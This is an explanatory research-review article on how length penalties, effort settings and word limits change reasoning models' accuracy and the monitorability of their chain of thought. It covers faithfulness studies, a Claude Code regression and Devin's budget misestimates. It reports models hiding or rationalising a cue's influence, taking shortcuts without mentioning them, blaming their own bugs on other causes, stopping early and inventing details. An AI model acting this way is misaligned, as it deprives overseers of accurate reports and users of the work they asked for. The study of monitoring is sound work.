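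*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) tested backtracking specifically, using Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Before RL, the researchers showed worked solutions with a fixed number of backtracks to Qwen3.5-2B. Examples with one backtrack helped the most, while examples with two or three left the model worse off than examples with none. After RL, it solved 35.2% of puzzles if the examples had no backtracks, 47.6% if they had one, 32.1% if they had two and 29.3% if they had three.

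The right amount of backtracking depends on the task. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) used Countdown and Sudoku to compare models that backtrack with models that write several separate solutions. Which approach did better depended partly on how deep a search the puzzle required. A drop from 19 backtracks to 6 could therefore improve results on some problems and worsen them on others.

### Telling waste from care

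A direct test is to record the model's answer before and after each check. Suppose 60 of a model's first 1,000 answers are wrong, and its checks correct 30 of them but spoil 2 right ones. The checks cut the errors from 60 to 32, even though more than 900 of them change nothing. If they corrected none, they would be wasted on that kind of problem, however careful they looked. The Amazon study ran a similar test, using software to cut off the original model's reasoning at the first correct answer. But the software used the answer key to decide where to stop, so the comparison can't show how much checks would help a model that has no answer key.

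The refactoring test suggests a second approach: changing the task so that the missing step matters. When a later method in the code needed an edit, the model wrote it out, so it had been skipping text that was irrelevant to the change. In the spelling test, however, the model sometimes didn't read every word, even though that was the only reliable way to find the error. Researchers could test reasoning in the same way by planting a mistake in a half-finished solution and seeing whether the original model, the shortened model and a control trained without a length penalty each notice it. They should compare the models on problems of equal difficulty, since a model may lose nothing by checking less on easy problems if it still checks as much as before on hard ones.

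Such tests need many more problems than the usual contests provide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 independent answers from each model. AIME has 30 problems a year. The Amazon researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem. This makes the average for those problems more precise but adds no new problems where a skipped check could matter.

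## Whether shortened reasoning still explains the answer

Developers and safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to find out why it gave an answer and whether something improper influenced it. A model that is penalized for every token may leave out what influenced its answer.

Suppose a doctor asks a model to choose between diagnoses and mentions that most colleagues favor option A, and the model picks A because of that remark. Admitting this takes a sentence and doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, so any length penalty discourages it, though a small one does so only slightly. The models in the experiments below were trained on mathematics, where no colleague's opinion comes up, so any effect on such admissions has to carry over from shorter mathematical reasoning.

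### Two measures of an explanation

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation that produced its answer, so they test for this through the model's behavior. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, uses two measures.

Faithfulness, in their sense, is how much the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The observer, which is another language model, sees a question and the model's answer to it. It then predicts the model's answer to a similar question, once without the reasoning behind the first answer and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

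faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original version of Olmo3-7B, an open reasoning model, observers predicted 64.2% of the answers correctly without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. The reasoning therefore added 13.7 of a possible 35.8 percentage points, which gives a faithfulness score of 38.4%. Most models can't score 100%, because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, even the best prediction is right only 60% of the time.

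Monitorability is whether a reader can tell from the reasoning that a cue, such as a user's opinion, changed the answer. Researchers ask each question with and without the cue. A monitor, usually another model, then reads the reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, introduced the score that Lewis-Lim and colleagues use:

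monitorability = detection rate × √(A × B)

A is the share of answers given without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. B is the same share for answers where the cue was present but the model didn't follow it. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing gets 0.

The detection rate needs a correction because a model may pick the hinted answer for other reasons. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model with no hint guesses among four options, so it picks any given one 25% of the time. When a hint points to one option, the model follows it 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets a perfect detection score. But the hint caused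 94% of them in this example, so the monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a perfect score. Researchers can't make the correction much more accurate, because they see only the overall rates with and without the hint, not the cause of each answer.

The result also depends on the reader. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that a more capable monitor may extract more information from the same text.

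### What happened in fifteen settings

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 contest mathematics problems, using three rewards described earlier: ThinkPrune's cut-off, L1's exact target lengths and Kimi's relative length term. They tested each L1 model at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes 15 settings in total. To measure faithfulness, they had the models make seven kinds of decision, such as whether an employee will leave a company, whether a patient has heart disease and which group a self-driving car should spare.

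Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows some of the largest changes and the clearest exceptions. Consistency is how often a model gave its most common answer when the researchers asked it the same question ten times.

| Model and reward | Cut in reasoning length | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 at 1,000 tokens | about 70% | 38.4% → 21.3% | 91.9% → 84.4% |
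| Qwen3-4B, Kimi's term | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% | 89.1% → 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% → 38.5% | 91.9% → 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% → 29.6% | 90.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi's term | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% |

Across all the settings, changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with changes in length (0.46). For example, Qwen3-8B trained with L1 scored 30.6% on faithfulness with a target of 512 tokens, slightly above the original model, but 25.3% with a target of 3,000 tokens.

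The correlation with consistency is partly built into the measure, since an inconsistent model lowers the best score any observer can reach. This lower maximum explains more than half of the drop in faithfulness in 8 of the 11 settings that had one. It explains only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, so most of the drop there came from reasoning that was less useful to the observer.

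The 15 settings come from only nine trained models, and the researchers compared these models with the originals, not with models given the same training without length pressure. RL on mathematics may itself make a model less consistent when it judges patients or bank customers. The ThinkPrune results are some evidence against this, because two of the three ThinkPrune models had the same kind of training and stayed about as consistent as before. But ThinkPrune applied the mildest pressure, since it doesn't penalize any answer that fits within the limit.

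### A deciding factor that no longer decides

The largest losses came from a task in which the models predicted diabetes from short patient descriptions. The original Olmo3-7B relied on glucose, answering "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others. Its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor, so an observer who read it could predict the model's answer for the next patient very well. Faithfulness on this task was 76.7%.

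After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model answered "yes" in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, about half of attempts for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and faithfulness fell to 11.8%.

A doctor reading one of these explanations would find nothing obviously missing. But the model might give the opposite answer if asked again, and the doctor would have to ask several times to find out. A longer explanation would not fix this, because an explanation cannot make an erratic decision predictable.

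On other tasks, training made the models more consistent. When Qwen3-4B predicted whether bank customers would accept an offer, L1 training raised its consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its faithfulness by about 20 points. Neither score measures whether the answers are right.

The reasoning was least helpful when a small difference between two cases changed the answer, which is often what a reader most wants explained. On such pairs, even the original models' reasoning lowered observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points compared with no reasoning. Training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

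One pair of patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Its reasoning about the first patient set genetic risk aside and relied on glucose, so all three observers who read that reasoning incorrectly predicted "no" for the second patient. All three predicted correctly when they hadn't read it. This failure involved no length penalty, so long reasoning does not guarantee a good explanation either.

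### Cues that a reader can still find

Monitorability held up better. In one test, the models advised a user whose preferences they could learn from a profile, emails or browsing history, and the monitor had to tell whether those preferences had changed the advice. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some wrote 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning began by summarizing the user's profile and related the answer to it, which takes only a sentence or two.

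The second test used 150 multiple-choice medical questions with a misleading cue that named a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it was correct. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The size of the drop depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model (correlation 0.68), rather than on the reasoning's length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against 0.83. A developer therefore can't rely on a minimum number of tokens to keep reasoning informative, and would need to compare each model trained to reason more briefly with its original.

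One question described a teenager with muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery, for whom the right treatment was dantrolene. The cue favored cyproheptadine instead. Both the original Qwen3-8B and the version with the 512-token target chose cyproheptadine, but only the original gave the cue as its reason, while the other justified the drug on clinical grounds. Across all the responses in which Qwen3-8B gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the cue in 6% of cases before training and 40% after. With Qwen3-4B, the more common change was an increase, from 11% to 37%, in reasoning that mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had already reached.

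Some models also followed the medical cues more often after training. A cue about what doctors most frequently diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of picking the wrong option by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 points after training with Kimi's term. The larger increase is worse for patients even if the cue's influence is always stated in the reasoning.

These results cover models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that answer single questions. The researchers wanted to include agents with hidden harmful side tasks, but even models of 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably enough to be worth testing.

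### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Two other experiments seem to contradict each other. Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty made models less open about using a hint, but in the 2026 experiment on side effects, the same reward made them more open. Both papers call this faithfulness, but it is closer to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues call monitorability, because it concerns whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

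Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor". The side-effects researchers had a judge model decide whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Under their rule, if a model notes the professor's view, says it will think independently, and then adopts the professor's answer, its reasoning does not count as faithful.

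Both rates can be correct for the same models. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times before training and 100 times after. A keyword search finds that its reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of the cases before training and 45 after. The stricter count, which includes only cases where the reasoning openly relies on the hint, rises from 20 to 30.

The side-effects researchers checked this on Arora and Zanette's own trained models. They reproduced the earlier figures within the margin of error for all but one model when they counted mentions. To match those figures, they had to try several positions for the hint, because moving it from the start of the prompt to the middle or end changed the rates considerably. When they counted reliance instead, the rate rose with the strength of the penalty for every type of hint.

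To judge whether the reasoning explains the answer, it is better to count cases where the model says it relied on a factor than cases where it only mentions one. If the model mentions the factor that caused its answer but then claims to have reached the answer independently, it misleads the reader about the cause. A mention is still somewhat useful, because a suspicious reader can use it to see where to look.

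The same researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and tested them on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The more the training had shortened a model's mathematical reasoning, the more often its reasoning mentioned relying on a hint. Part of the rise may come from a shift toward answer lengths at which the original model already mentioned hints more often. The researchers estimate that this shift leaves about 59% of the rise unaccounted for in the most heavily penalized model, and they found no convincing explanation for that portion.

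The researchers also asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input, phrasing the question both positively and negatively to cancel out any tendency to say "yes". The penalized model more often said that it had been, even when the reasoning it was shown came from the original model. Showing it the original model's reasoning makes the comparison fairer, but also makes the result weaker evidence of candor, because the penalized model didn't produce the answer it was asked about. It may simply be more likely to agree that a hint visible in the text mattered.

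The side-effects results still partly conflict with those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who found that heavy compression made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor in their medical test. The side-effects experiment found the opposite trend in the same model family, but the two experiments used different rewards, cues and scores. The side-effects rate covers only questions where the model switched its answer to the hinted one, and training can change which questions those are. It also has no equivalent of A and B, which lower the monitorability score when a monitor raises false alarms. Computing both scores on the same trained models would show how much of the disagreement is due to the scoring.

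### Missing steps and unclear ones

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage and legibility separately. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output, and legibility is whether a person can follow it. The shortened medical answers were legible, but they lost coverage when they left out the cue.

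A length penalty can also make reasoning less legible. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor and tested this on toy tasks. In a task about coin flips, the penalty led the model to use ambiguous abbreviations. A lone "t" might stand for "tails" or for "turn the coin over". The penalty applied to reasoning above a fixed length, and almost every word in the task carried information the model needed. Ordinary reasoning contains much more repetition, which a model can drop before it has to abbreviate anything important, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability.

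*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a length penalty, because a length penalty depends on how much a model writes, not on what the reasoning says. But the accident shows that a penalty can affect text its designers didn't intend it to, as may also have happened in the refactoring experiment.

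### Why reasoning may get thinner anyway

Guan and colleagues compared models at several effort settings and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. One of their tests used physics problems that have only a few valid solution methods. To find the speed of a muon from its lifetime and the distance it travels, for example, a model has to use one of three approaches from special relativity. If it gets the right answer but the monitor finds none of them in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out a step that the model almost certainly took.

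This is only indirect evidence about length penalties. The researchers changed the effort setting when the model answered, not the reward in training, and a higher setting lets a model reason more as well as write more of its reasoning down. The researchers also found that RL in general did not make their models materially harder to monitor. Anthropic researchers had earlier observed the reverse pattern within a single effort setting, where models more often acknowledged a hint in their shorter responses. A model may write more when it is struggling to justify an answer, so the length of individual responses is a poor guide to the effect of changing the effort setting.

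Guan and colleagues cite both length penalties and larger models' lower reliance on written reasoning as reasons to expect reasoning to become less informative. Evidence for the second reason is growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any length penalty applies.

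Sparse reasoning in a new model therefore doesn't prove that its developer penalized length. The two causes may also reinforce each other. If a model can work out a step without writing it down, writing the step adds little accuracy, so even a mild length penalty can remove it. Accuracy would then stay about the same while the explanation disappeared, and a developer who tracked only accuracy and length would consider the change a success.

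Developers can recover some of the lost information by using more computation. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model at high effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, though it needed more computation overall. Asking a model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies also improved monitorability substantially in many of their tests.

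## Lower effort settings and word limits in a deployed coding agent

A higher effort setting can make a model's reasoning easier to follow, but the user waits longer and pays more. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort setting in its coding agent, Claude Code. Over the next six weeks it made two more changes to save time and tokens. All three made the agent worse for some users, and by April 20 Anthropic had reversed or repaired them all. The company published a detailed account, which readers can compare with logs that users kept.

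### How an effort setting works

Most of Anthropic's current models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic, like DeepSeek, writes the level into the prompt. *Effort*, Anthropic's documentation page for the setting, describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model at low effort still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort.

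At lower effort settings, the model also starts acting without first explaining its plan and makes fewer tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to open a file or run a test. Lower effort can therefore mean less checking as well as shorter reasoning. Anthropic warns that its small model Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early at low effort when the agent prompt is long.

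An effort level applies to a single request, unlike a length penalty in training, so the user can raise it for the next one. Anthropic tells developers that the same level produces different amounts of reasoning on Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, so a level's name doesn't stand for a fixed amount.

Developers used to give Anthropic's models a fixed token budget for reasoning. With adaptive reasoning, the model decides whether to reason about each request, and for how long. An agent's task involves many requests, because the scaffold sends the result of each tool call back to the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the first request after a user's message usually gets most of the reasoning. Requests that only process a tool's result may get none, even at max effort, and reasoning per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows.

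This saves tokens on routine steps, but the model can misjudge which steps are routine. A user who has chosen high effort may then get an answer produced without any reasoning. Anthropic previously wrote on its page that the model "almost always thinks" at high effort, but the current version makes clear that no level guarantees any reasoning.

### Where extra effort improves accuracy

On easy tasks, the effort level may make no difference to accuracy. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave one model a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the code and about a third longer on the problems.

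Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Low-effort-first reasoning*, found the same on 17 mostly easy tasks with Sonnet 4.6. The model passed 16 of them at every effort level. The full set cost 2.09 cents at high effort and 1.19 cents at low. They also tried starting at low effort and moving up only when a simple automatic check rejected the answer. This cost 1.48 cents and fixed nothing, because the model failed the remaining task, a letter-counting question, at every level.

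Tests this small can easily miss a benefit from high effort. If high effort succeeded where low effort failed on one task in twenty, a 17-task test would still show no difference 42% of the time. The saving is also small compared with the cost of a mistake. At these prices, low effort saves about 53 cents per thousand tasks, so one extra failure in those thousand would cancel the saving if it cost the user more than 53 cents.

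Harder tasks benefit more from higher effort. Saxton notes that published benchmarks of long coding and agent tasks show these gains, with diminishing returns at the highest levels. Too much effort can also do harm. He quotes a September 2026 Anthropic post, which acknowledges that a model may keep deliberating after it has run out of evidence and that this "can degrade answer quality".

A model at low effort can choose a shorter way to reach an answer, but a hard output limit can cut the model off before it finishes. On Anthropic's API, the limit covers both the reasoning and the answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which Anthropic uses in a sample request, a model that reasons for 4,000 tokens has only 96 left for its answer. Raising the effort level without raising the limit can therefore make the result worse.

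Cut-offs can do less damage than strong pressure to be brief. In the StartLux-Decision experiment, the model that often ran out of tokens while reasoning was still more accurate than the one made brief by a length penalty.

### Three changes to Claude Code

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traces the problems with Claude Code to three changes. All three affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but only the word limits affected the newer Opus 4.7.

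| Change | In effect, 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits and lower token use |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to a session |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter output |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. For some users, the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. It also made usage limits last longer.

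Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and a more visible way to change the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7 the company restored the higher default.

Anthropic's tests had detected a loss, but the company misjudged how much it would matter. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, had called medium effort a sweet spot "for most users". Medium effort can suit most users and still leave others much worse off. Suppose it makes no difference on 95 tasks out of 100, but lowers the success rate on the other five from 80% to 40%. The average success rate falls by only two percentage points, but someone who works only on tasks like those five now fails three times as often.

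Accounts differ on how well users knew about the change. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineering blog's account of the episode, claims that Anthropic did not tell them, but Cherny and the company's report both describe a message in the program that explained it. One user who replied to Cherny had still missed the change until the output got much worse, and lost about a day of work.

**Deleted reasoning.** Claude Code sends the conversation so far to the model with every request. Anthropic's servers cache the work already done to avoid repeating it, but they discard the cache after a period of inactivity. Returning to a long session after that is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a comment in which Cherny gave the example of a 900,000-token conversation left idle for an hour. The next message could use up a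 significant share of the user's allowance.

On March 26 Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. When a user returned after an idle hour, the software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, leaving less text to process. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the software deleted the current turn's reasoning too. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

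The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Deleting reasoning altered cached text, so the servers had to process more of the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their usage limits faster than expected. Shorter cache lifetimes may also have contributed. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Sean Swanson analyzed 119,866 requests and found that, from early March, most newly cached text expired after five minutes instead of an hour.

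The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

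This change is weaker evidence about efficiency pressure than the other two because a programming error caused most of the damage. Without the error, the software would still have deleted the older reasoning once, but Anthropic gives no estimate of how much harm that would have done.

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. When the company released the model on April 16, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

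Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss in performance from the word limits. While investigating the complaints, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limits in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

A drop on one evaluation could be chance, though that is less likely when two models show it. The company calls the effect "outsized" for one addition to the prompt, but also says the limits harmed coding in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% figure doesn't show what the same limits would do in another product.

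Adaptive reasoning may help explain the drop. If the model skips its reasoning after a tool call, it can only work out what the result means in the text before the next call, and twenty-five words leave room for little more than announcing the next step. Anthropic doesn't give this explanation, and testing it would require comparing the limits' effect on turns with and without separate reasoning.

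A Reddit user cited by InfoQ said that the prompt still contained brevity instructions after April 20. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which are different from the word limits, so Anthropic may have removed the limits, as it said it had, and left other requests for brevity in place.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. By late April, Fortune (2026) was reporting that several heavy users had canceled their subscriptions. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, which the company denied to Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

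### One team's logs

The most detailed outside evidence is in issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page, which Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed in early April. Her colleague Ben Vanik supplied the data, and Claude wrote the analysis, published as benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, all from work on complex, low-level software.

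| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the early period, the agent typically read the file it was about to change, related files and tests before making an edit. Later it often read only the file it was changing, or nothing. Some of its edits inserted code between a comment and the function the comment described.

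These are counts of logged actions, so the agents' behavior probably did change. It is hard to blame the three changes that Anthropic later described, because most of the decline came before any of them. Reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the company lowered the default effort. The caching bug began only a week before the data end, and the word limits came after the data end. InfoQ nevertheless writes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes.

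Adaptive reasoning fits the dates better, since it became the default on February 9. But Opus 4.6 launched the same day, and the team went from running one to three agent sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March. Vanik has also said that he had turned adaptive reasoning off and set effort to the maximum. If so, neither default explains what happened in his sessions.

The analysis attributes the drop in quality to a different change. Between March 5 and March 12, Anthropic stopped showing the model's reasoning in Claude Code. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. The analysis's figures support him on the timing. They put the typical length of a block of reasoning at about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, before the change, and 600 after it.

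Vanik estimated the last of these lengths, where the text was hidden, from the length of the coded signature that comes with each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, the signature's length and the text's length had a correlation of 0.971. The estimate would be wrong if Anthropic changed the signatures when it changed the display.

The analysis also found that the agent had begun to stop early or avoid responsibility for problems. Vanik wrote a script, called a stop hook, that searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue?" and "good stopping point". If the script found one, it told the agent to keep working. The analysis reports 173 such cases after March 8, about 10 a day, and none before.

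The count of zero for the earlier period is weak evidence, because the team wrote the script in response to this behavior and added each phrase after an incident. The script couldn't have caught earlier cases unless someone ran it on the old logs. Not every match was a fault, either, since the phrase "existing bug" triggers the script even if the agent has correctly reported a bug that was already there. The largest category, with 73 cases, was blaming problems on something other than the agent's own changes, while premature stopping accounted for only 18.

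The total of 173 cases also doesn't match its breakdowns, which add up to 149 across the five categories and 176 across the daily counts. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last. Reads per edit ranged from 5.2 to 21.8 within those first weeks, so 6.6 is an unsteady baseline.

The claim about cost is the least reliable. The analysis estimates that the team's usage would have cost $345 in February and $42,121 in March at list prices, and attributes much of the rise to agents redoing bad work. But the team was also running many more agents in March. The February record is probably incomplete too. It lists 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and a prompt normally leads to at least one request.

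### Invented details on turns without reasoning

Another user sent Anthropic five transcripts that gave more direct evidence about adaptive reasoning. Cherny found in them that the model had made up a version number for the payment company Stripe's programming interface, part of a code identifying a software revision, and a list of software packages. All the requests used high effort, so the lower default could not have caused these errors. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented these details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

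This suggests that the model sometimes failed to reason when it needed to, as Cherny concluded at the time. But the transcripts came from someone complaining about errors, and Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning were correct. Many routine turns have no reasoning because they don't need it. To measure the risk, Anthropic would have to compare error rates on similar turns with and without reasoning, preferably by forcing the model to reason on a random half of them.

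As a temporary fix, Cherny suggested a setting that turns adaptive reasoning off and gives the model a fixed budget. One user replied that it made a huge difference, but another soon reported more poor answers with the setting on. *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions a user who saw no invented details in 20 hours after switching, but used 30 to 40% more tokens. Anthropic's April report doesn't list adaptive reasoning among the causes of the decline.

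Developers can't use this fix on Anthropic's strongest current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, because adaptive reasoning is always on. They can still see how many reasoning tokens each response used, which Vanik had asked for, among other things. A scaffold could use that count to flag an answer that gives a version number without any reasoning, and have the agent look the number up.

A scaffold can also catch skipped work without measuring how much the model reasoned, for example by blocking an edit to a file that the agent has not read. *Thinking Depth Regression* argues that such a rule is more dependable than a prompt asking the agent to be careful, because a model is least likely to follow the prompt on the turns when it reasons least. Its author had not yet added that rule, but already required a review at max effort before any code could leave the developer's machine. With this review,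 most turns can use less compute, and the extra effort goes where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

### The safeguards Anthropic promised

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep using ablations to measure the effect of each line. Any change that might make the agent less capable would also go through a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which the company watches the change for a time before releasing it fully. More employees would use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

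The prompt tests address the word limits most directly, since the same method exposed the problem in April. They could still miss harm from overlapping instructions. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, and either is enough to make the agent skip something, removing one at a time changes nothing, so engineers would have to remove both to see the effect.

A gradual rollout might have exposed the caching bug, but only if engineers compared sessions that had been idle with sessions that had not, because a fault in a small group of sessions can go unnoticed in an average across all users. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the changes that introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The company therefore said it would give the reviewer access to more of its code.

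Wider tests would have done less to prevent the lower effort default, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort was slightly less capable. To avoid repeating that mistake, Anthropic needs to measure performance on hard tasks separately and decide how large a drop is acceptable.

Having more employees use the public version of Claude Code would narrow one gap between testing and real use. The gap is partly deliberate, since Anthropic's employees get features first, according to Willison's notes on a 2026 interview. This can catch faults before customers encounter them, but it also means that some employees use different software from the public.

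Later evidence on whether the safeguards work is indirect. Medium effort is now the default for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's API, although that does not determine the default in Claude Code. Returning to medium doesn't necessarily repeat the mistake of March, because a newer model may do better at medium than an older one did at high. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. The company now advises developers to test several levels on their own tasks instead of carrying over a setting from an earlier model.

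## Agents that track their remaining tokens or time

The word limits in Claude Code applied to each message the agent wrote. An agent on a long task also has a total budget of tokens or time, and it may work differently as that budget runs down. Its behavior then depends on its estimate of how much is left, which can be wrong.

The simplest way to tell an agent its budget is for the scaffold to supply a counter, such as a line reading "137 seconds left" before each message. Without a counter, the model has to estimate from the conversation so far, which is harder for time than for tokens because the text doesn't show how much time has passed. Training can also give a model habits tied to a limit, such as summarizing its work once a conversation gets long. To an observer, such a habit looks much like an estimate, because in both cases the agent starts to hurry without a visible counter.

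### Devin's wrong estimates

In September 2025 the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition considered Sonnet 4.5 the first model aware of its own context window. Near the limit, the model began to summarize its work and make decisions faster. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition's researchers wrote that it "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that these wrong estimates were very precise. A developer who saw such an exact number in the model's output might trust it without checking.

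Engineers call this behavior "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, a thread about Cognition's post *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Kellogg (2025) guessed that Anthropic had trained the model to work with files and summaries the way Claude Code does. Despite the context anxiety, the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast as the old one and 12% better on Cognition's own tests.

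Cognition fixed the problem by changing the limit the model seemed to have. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the company turned on a test version of the model with a million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, and the model went back to working normally.

Suppose a model has used 150,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window and estimates that it has 20,000 left, when it has 50,000. It may then skip a 25,000-token round of testing that would have fit. With a million-token window, the same 30,000-token error would give an estimate of 820,000 tokens left, so the model would have no reason to skip the tests.

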